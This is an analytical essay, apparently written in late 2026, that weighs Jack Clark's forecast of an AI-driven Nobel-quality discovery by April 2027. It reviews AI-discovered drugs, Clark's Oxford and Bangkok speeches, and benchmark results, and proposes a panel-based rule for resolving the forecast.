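One Insilico AI program ranked proteins that a drug might act on, and the company chose an enzyme called TNIK. Another generated and improved molecules to block it, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Zuojun Xu, who leads the new trial, said that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis before. But biologists already knew that TNIK helps control a signalling pathway called Wnt, and earlier studies had connected Wnt with scarring in the lungs. Choosing TNIK was therefore less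 original than it sounds, though apparently nobody else had developed a drug based on that connection.

An early (Phase IIa) trial in China gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 in those on the placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about equally common in every group.

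Improvement is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average considerably. Insilico also reports that the drug lowered patients' "biological age" on six scales. These scales are statistical estimates and do not show that anyone will live longer.

The Phase III trial should settle whether the drug works. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. If the two groups are equal in size, each will be about nine times as large as the groups in the earlier trial, which should cut the random error in the averages to about a third. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, so even the first patient will not finish before September 2027. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III, if all goes well.

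If it succeeds, rentosertib could be the first strong evidence that an AI system can find a new way to treat a serious disease. To be comparable to the work that won the 2018 medicine prize, blocking TNIK, the drug's target, would probably have to help in several scarring diseases. James Allison and Tasuku Honjo shared that prize for showing that drugs can block the signals that restrain the immune system and let it attack cancer, an idea that now underlies many treatments. The TNIK discovery would also fit Clark's forecast poorly, since Insilico chose the target around 2019. The only later discovery date that makes much sense is when the large trial proves the effect in patients, which will be too late for the forecast.

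Two other drugs are further along but less original. Zasocitinib, which Takeda bought for $4 billion, treats psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches of skin. Awesome Capital (2026) describes it as designed with AI, although its developers also relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules. In two large trials, about 30% of patients ended up with completely clear skin. In June 2026 it beat an existing drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Chu, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). Serious side effects affected 3% of patients taking zasocitinib and less than 1% of those taking a placebo, according to AJMC (2026). Sotyktu blocks the same protein in the same way, and Dermatology Times places both drugs in a single class, so zasocitinib is a better version of something doctors already had.

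Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19, won conditional approval in China in September 2026. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that chemists searched a library of 49 billion compounds with a method that labels each one with a strand of DNA. This left more than 100 candidates, which an AI model reduced to nine within days. Six of the nine were highly active. The model saved the chemists a lot of testing, but the DNA-labelled search had already ruled out nearly all the compounds.

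Drugs from AI companies may be more likely to succeed than other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of their Phase II drugs move on to the next stage, compared with 29% in the industry as a whole, but warns that the data are limited. If AI companies had tested 20 drugs, each with a 29% chance of moving on, at least nine (45%) would still do so by chance about 9% of the time. The companies may also have picked easier diseases, or been more willing to continue after a weak result.

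Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded to apply AlphaFold's approach to medicines, raised $5 billion in November 2026. Despite raising at least $7.7 billion in total, it has no drug in clinical trials, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

### From suggestion to accepted discovery

Scientists accept an AI's suggestion as an important discovery only after somebody has tested it, other laboratories have repeated the test, researchers have explained the result, and people have found it useful. These stages can overlap and vary greatly in length. The times without AI in this table are rough, and the last column gives the clearest gains from the cases above.

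| Stage | Usual time without AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Weeks to years | Two or three days for Co-Scientist and for Gemini with Maria |
| First experiments | Weeks to months for a reaction, years for a drug | About four weeks for the October reaction; no clear gain in drug trials |
| Independent replication | Months to years | None measured |
| Mechanism | Often many years | None measured |
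| Demonstrated use | Often a decade or more | Perhaps 18 to 30 months saved before trials of rentosertib |

AI has shortened the first stage most, but scientists often already had enough ideas. Coley (2026) argues in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that AI has sped up the design of molecules, but that the obstacle to practical impact lies elsewhere. *AI agents for MOFs and COFs discovery* describes some obstacles in research on porous crystals: chemists report their recipes in ways that are hard to compare, measurements take a lot of work to interpret, and computer predictions can rarely be turned directly into laboratory instructions.

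Robots have clearly sped up experiments when the samples are small and a reaction takes hours. Molecule.one (2025) said that its laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week, and at that rate the 10,080 reactions in the GPT-5.4 project would take less than a week. The project still took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sending the results to outside experts on 4 June. Most of that time must have been spent choosing proposals, preparing materials, interpreting data, checking by hand and writing. The October project took a third as long, which may be due to better models, more practice or a different problem.

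Nobody has measured these gains against a proper control group. The best-known attempt was a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Most of the remaining evidence consists of researchers comparing a recent success with their memory of how long such work used to take.

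Replication depends on other people deciding that a result is worth their time. A cheap reaction that uses ordinary chemicals could spread within months, but few laboratories will repeat a finding about yeast and caffeine. Working out a reaction's mechanism can take much longer. Chemists first reported Chan–Lam coupling in 1998, and in 2017 they were still clarifying important parts of how it works. OpenAI lists how TEMPO produces its effect among the open questions.

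In medicine, AI saves time early in a project, but the long delays come later. Singh (*AI in drug discovery*, 2026) says that Insilico took 18 months to go from a target to a molecule ready for safety studies, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. If regulators approve that molecule, rentosertib, in 2029 or 2030, the project will have lasted ten or eleven years, and AI would have shortened it by roughly an eighth to a fifth.

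Stanislaw Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, hopes that systems like Maria will eventually run tens of thousands of rounds of experiments by themselves and come up with ideas that people would not. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, he stresses how open-ended the goal of the GPT-5.4 project already was. The October project ran for only a few rounds, and people rescued it after the first.

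Clark's deadline applies only to the discovery, so speed in the first two stages matters most. A team that asked a model for a new reaction in March 2027 could have the first confirmed results by the end of April, but a team testing whether a new drug stops a slowly progressing disease would need to have started treating patients long before then.

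## How did the forecast stand in early December 2026?

By 6 December 2026, 200 days had passed since the Oxford lecture. There were 145 days left until the end of April 2027, the fairest reading of Clark's deadline, and 165 days left until 20 May, when the 12 months given in press reports end. Clark does not seem to have claimed that the forecast had come true, or to have changed the date.

Clark could have made much more of two recent results if he had wanted to claim early that his forecast had come true. In early November, he reported in *Import AI 480* that an AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. He treated the proof as a sign of how fast science was changing but did not mention prizes. Two issues earlier, he had covered a magnetic material that a researcher designed on a computer with a team of AI agents,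 and he told readers that it was not "a meaningful result in itself".

He also kept to at least one other date on his timeline. When pressed in a live interview hosted by Wisdom of Crowds in New York in June, he named 2028 as the year AI might start designing its own successors, the same year he had given in Oxford.

### From summer doubts to the singularity

Clark's view of AI's creativity changed a good deal between the summer and the autumn. In *Import AI 467*, he discussed an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The people who wrote those papers then graded the model's versions as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, one of them strongly. The model had handled the engineering well, but it settled on a narrow approach early and struggled to abandon it when it wasn't working. Clark took this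 as a sign that the singularity might come later than expected.

In the same issue, he reported that an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. He suggested that either AI was beginning to show creative intuition, or it could now solve extremely hard problems once people had pointed it in the right direction. Even the second possibility would be enough for the Nobel forecast.

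By 17 October Clark had decided that "the singularity is here". He said so in the Per Jacobsson lecture, which he gave to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He took the idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that progress would become far faster once something more intelligent than people was driving it. In November Clark gave his own definition of the singularity as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

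Clark's definition is easier to satisfy than Vinge's. Thousands of pages of correct proofs that nobody has had time to read would meet it, even if they changed nothing outside mathematics. It also fits poorly with the Nobel forecast, because a discovery wins a prize only after people have understood it and seen why it matters. If results arrive faster than scientists can absorb them, a good one may wait longer to be noticed. AI may also help scientists absorb them, though. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof is still very far from an explanation that a person could follow.

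### What the Bangkok speech added

Clark gave examples from three areas. In mathematics, he mentioned proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, several Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and find drug candidates, and some drugs designed largely by AI were already in trials. In robotics, AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

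Clark thought the most important fact was that a single frontier model could do most of these jobs. That is a fair description of the mathematics but a poor one of the drugs, because the drugs furthest along came from specialised programs that chemists were using years before today's frontier models existed.

The speech also relied on test scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%, and the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath had gone from 2% to 94%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) adds that the model got its 67.7% using tools, and that the 94% covers 295 problems in the first three tiers of a revised FrontierMath, leaving out 43 problems in a separate fourth tier.

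Clark's best evidence was the physics test on which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. But according to EconoTimes, the physicists behind the test caution that success on problems people assign has not yet produced new AI-led advances in theoretical physics. Clark's published speech does not include that caution, which bears directly on whether high scores lead to discoveries.

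Clark was vaguer about timing in Bangkok than in Oxford, where he had predicted a Nobel Prize-winning discovery by April 2027. In Bangkok he said that 2026 had brought the "first signs" that AI might be capable of frontier science, and that science as a whole would speed up "in the coming years". This was bolder about the present but more cautious about the near future. The two speeches are consistent, since one great discovery can happen long before science as a whole speeds up. But the Bangkok speech alone gave no reason to expect one by April.

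Clark also said much more about obstacles than he had in May. In Bangkok he warned that the world had too few scientists to oversee the work, too few laboratories to test new materials and drugs, and too few large instruments. Having many proposed drugs would be of little use, he said, if only a handful could be tested. He urged governments to start building these facilities. Hardly any laboratory they commission now will be ready by April 2027, so an experimental discovery would have to come from existing equipment.

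### The November checkpoint

In Oxford, Clark predicted that by November 2026, the first date on his timeline, AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to advancing science and to the risk of bioweapons. That date has passed, but he did not say how to measure this.

Drug trials are a poor test of the scientific half because they run years behind the technology. Even a perfect result in the large trial of rentosertib, the lung drug, would mainly show how good AI was at biology around 2019, when Insilico chose the target. Nobody will have comparable evidence about the models of November 2026 for several years.

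AI systems had proposed hypotheses about bacteria, liver scarring and yeast that experiments later supported. This made them highly relevant to biology in a modest sense, though they were not yet directing biological research. On 16 November, Clark (2026) described the start-up Petrichor in *Import AI 481* as a glimpse of the future. Petrichor was building a biology laboratory for AI models to use much as they use web search. A model would describe an experiment in plain language and receive the data without a person relaying messages.

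On the risk side, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that older models made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Anthropic's precautions are a good reason to consider the risk relevant, but they don't show how large it is.

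The checkpoint was roughly met, on an undemanding reading. This adds little to the case for the Nobel forecast, because much of what the checkpoint described was already true when Clark stated it. Suppose a reader thinks Clark is equally likely to be a reliable or an unreliable forecaster. If a reliable one would get such an easy prediction right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time, his success should raise the reader's confidence that he is reliable only from 50% to 54%.

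### What could change the odds by April

The discovery may already have happened. If there are three prize-winning discoveries a year, as in the earlier rough calculation, and AI contributes enough to count in a fifth of them, the chance of at least one such discovery between the lecture and the end of April is 43%. The chance of one in the first 200 days is 28%. Most prize-winning discoveries take years to stand out, so the absence of an obvious winner by December lowers the 43% only a little. It mainly rules out a discovery like AlphaFold, whose importance specialists saw at once.

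The odds for the remaining months depend partly on how quickly AI's share of discoveries grows. If that share doubled to two-fifths for the last 145 days, the overall chance would rise from 43% to 55%.

Some scientists are already using models stronger than any on sale, which is one reason to expect growth. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day. A physicist or chemist with the same access might do as well on a problem that the Nobel committees care about.

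AI may also be speeding up its own development. In November METR published a report on how much faster AI research had become, and several forecasters brought their dates forward. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now treats 2027 as the baseline year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Mowshowitz accepts that this is possible but thinks people have overreacted, and tells readers to be prepared for the world to look mostly normal in 2029. Even if Kokotajlo is right, an explosion in the second half of 2027 would come too late for Clark's May 2027 deadline.

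Wider use of existing models seems more likely to lead to such a discovery than a sudden jump in capability. As more teams try capable models on their hardest problems, the chance that one of them succeeds rises. Clark thinks the work on the magnet would previously have taken a team months, but one researcher did it with agents. A physics student in Tokyo told him that AI could already do many experiments and asked which ones people should keep for themselves.

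Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei presented the delay alongside a five-part plan for AI legislation. The delay probably matters little for the forecast, because a model that started its main training in December would be unlikely to reach many scientists by April anyway.

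Amodei has paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. This could matter more, because a stronger model might be available to only a few selected teams for months. But OpenAI and Google can still release their new models, and a newer model isn't always more useful to a scientist. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but worse in many practical ways, and still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, an older model.

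The time experiments take is a harder limit. Clark reported that Petrichor promises results only "as quickly as the biology allows". The October project with Gemini and Maria took 31 days from idea to validation, so fewer than five projects of that length could run back to back in the time left. Most work with animals or patients takes longer.

AI can shorten some of the steps around an experiment. Gillespie (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder*, quotes Clark as saying that Anthropic helped the makers of the diabetes drug Ozempic cut the time needed to process and format trial results from about two months to a week. For a trial that follows patients for 52 weeks, this would reduce the total only from about 61 weeks to 53, because the patients would still need the same year of treatment.

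### A rule for judging the forecast

Since Clark gave no resolution rule, somebody else would have to write one, preferably before the deadline. A workable version could have four parts.

The first is a list of candidates, fixed on 30 April 2027. It would cover discoveries made since 20 May 2026, each dated from the day the team had the result and good evidence for it. Teams that had not published by the time the list was fixed could deposit a sealed, time-stamped description and reveal it later. The list should be long, perhaps 50 entries, because picking winners early is difficult. A fixed list would miss any discovery whose importance nobody suspected, but without one, the forecast's supporters could search old papers after every Nobel announcement until they found a use of AI.

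The AI must also have supplied at least one hypothesis, design, proof or interpretation that the team needed and that would have earned a person a place on the team. Sorting data would not be enough. Judges should decide in 2027 whether the AI met this requirement, while the evidence is still available.

A panel of specialists would make these decisions. Nine people would be enough, three each from physics, chemistry and medicine, with outside advisers for narrower subjects. None should work for an AI company or receive funding from one, which will exclude some of the best-qualified physicists. A candidate discovery would need six votes to join the list, and each member would also write down the probability that it will win a Nobel Prize. For the press version of the forecast, the panel could add any discoveries made between 1 and 20 May, then vote separately on whether each discovery is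 of Nobel quality.

The last part is a series of reviews after 5, 10 and 20 years, in April 2032, 2037 and 2047. The forecast comes true as soon as a listed discovery wins. Until then it stays open, and the panel updates its probabilities using replications, practical uses and other awards. It should not simply mark the forecast false in 2047, because about half of recent science laureates waited more than 20 years. If three candidates were still in the running, with chances of 10%, 5% and 5%, the probability that at least one would eventually win is

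1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 19%

as long as their chances are independent. The final verdict would then be "unconfirmed, with a 19% chance", which is less satisfying than a yes or no but more accurate.

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof makes a good trial case. Roughly, the conjecture implies that quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones only on problems with some special structure. The proof would do well at first and then run into trouble:

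| Part of the rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Made in the right period | Yes, if the system's logs confirm the date |
| Minimum AI contribution | Yes, because the system found the proof |
| Team of humans and AI | Yes, if the start-up's staff chose the problem and checked what the proof meant |
| Place on the list | Doubtful, because it is a theorem about computation |
| Review in 2032 | Open, unless physicists have found an important use for it |
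| Review in 2047 | Probably unconfirmed, with a chance well below 1% |

The main difficulty is the field. The 2025 physics prize went to John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis for experiments on electrical circuits that later helped people build quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could quickly break widely used codes. He has not won a Nobel Prize, even though his result has had far more influence than a proof about when such speed is possible.

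The magnet would fail sooner, because no laboratory has yet made it and measured its magnetism. The panel would have only a prediction to consider. According to the agents' calculations, the magnet's atoms need to form a checkerboard pattern, which breaks down at about 680°C. Making this kind of material normally takes 900 to 1,300°C, so the atoms would probably end up out of order. If a laboratory made the magnet and measured its magnetism by 30 April, it could go on the list, though it would still need to prove far more useful than existing magnets.
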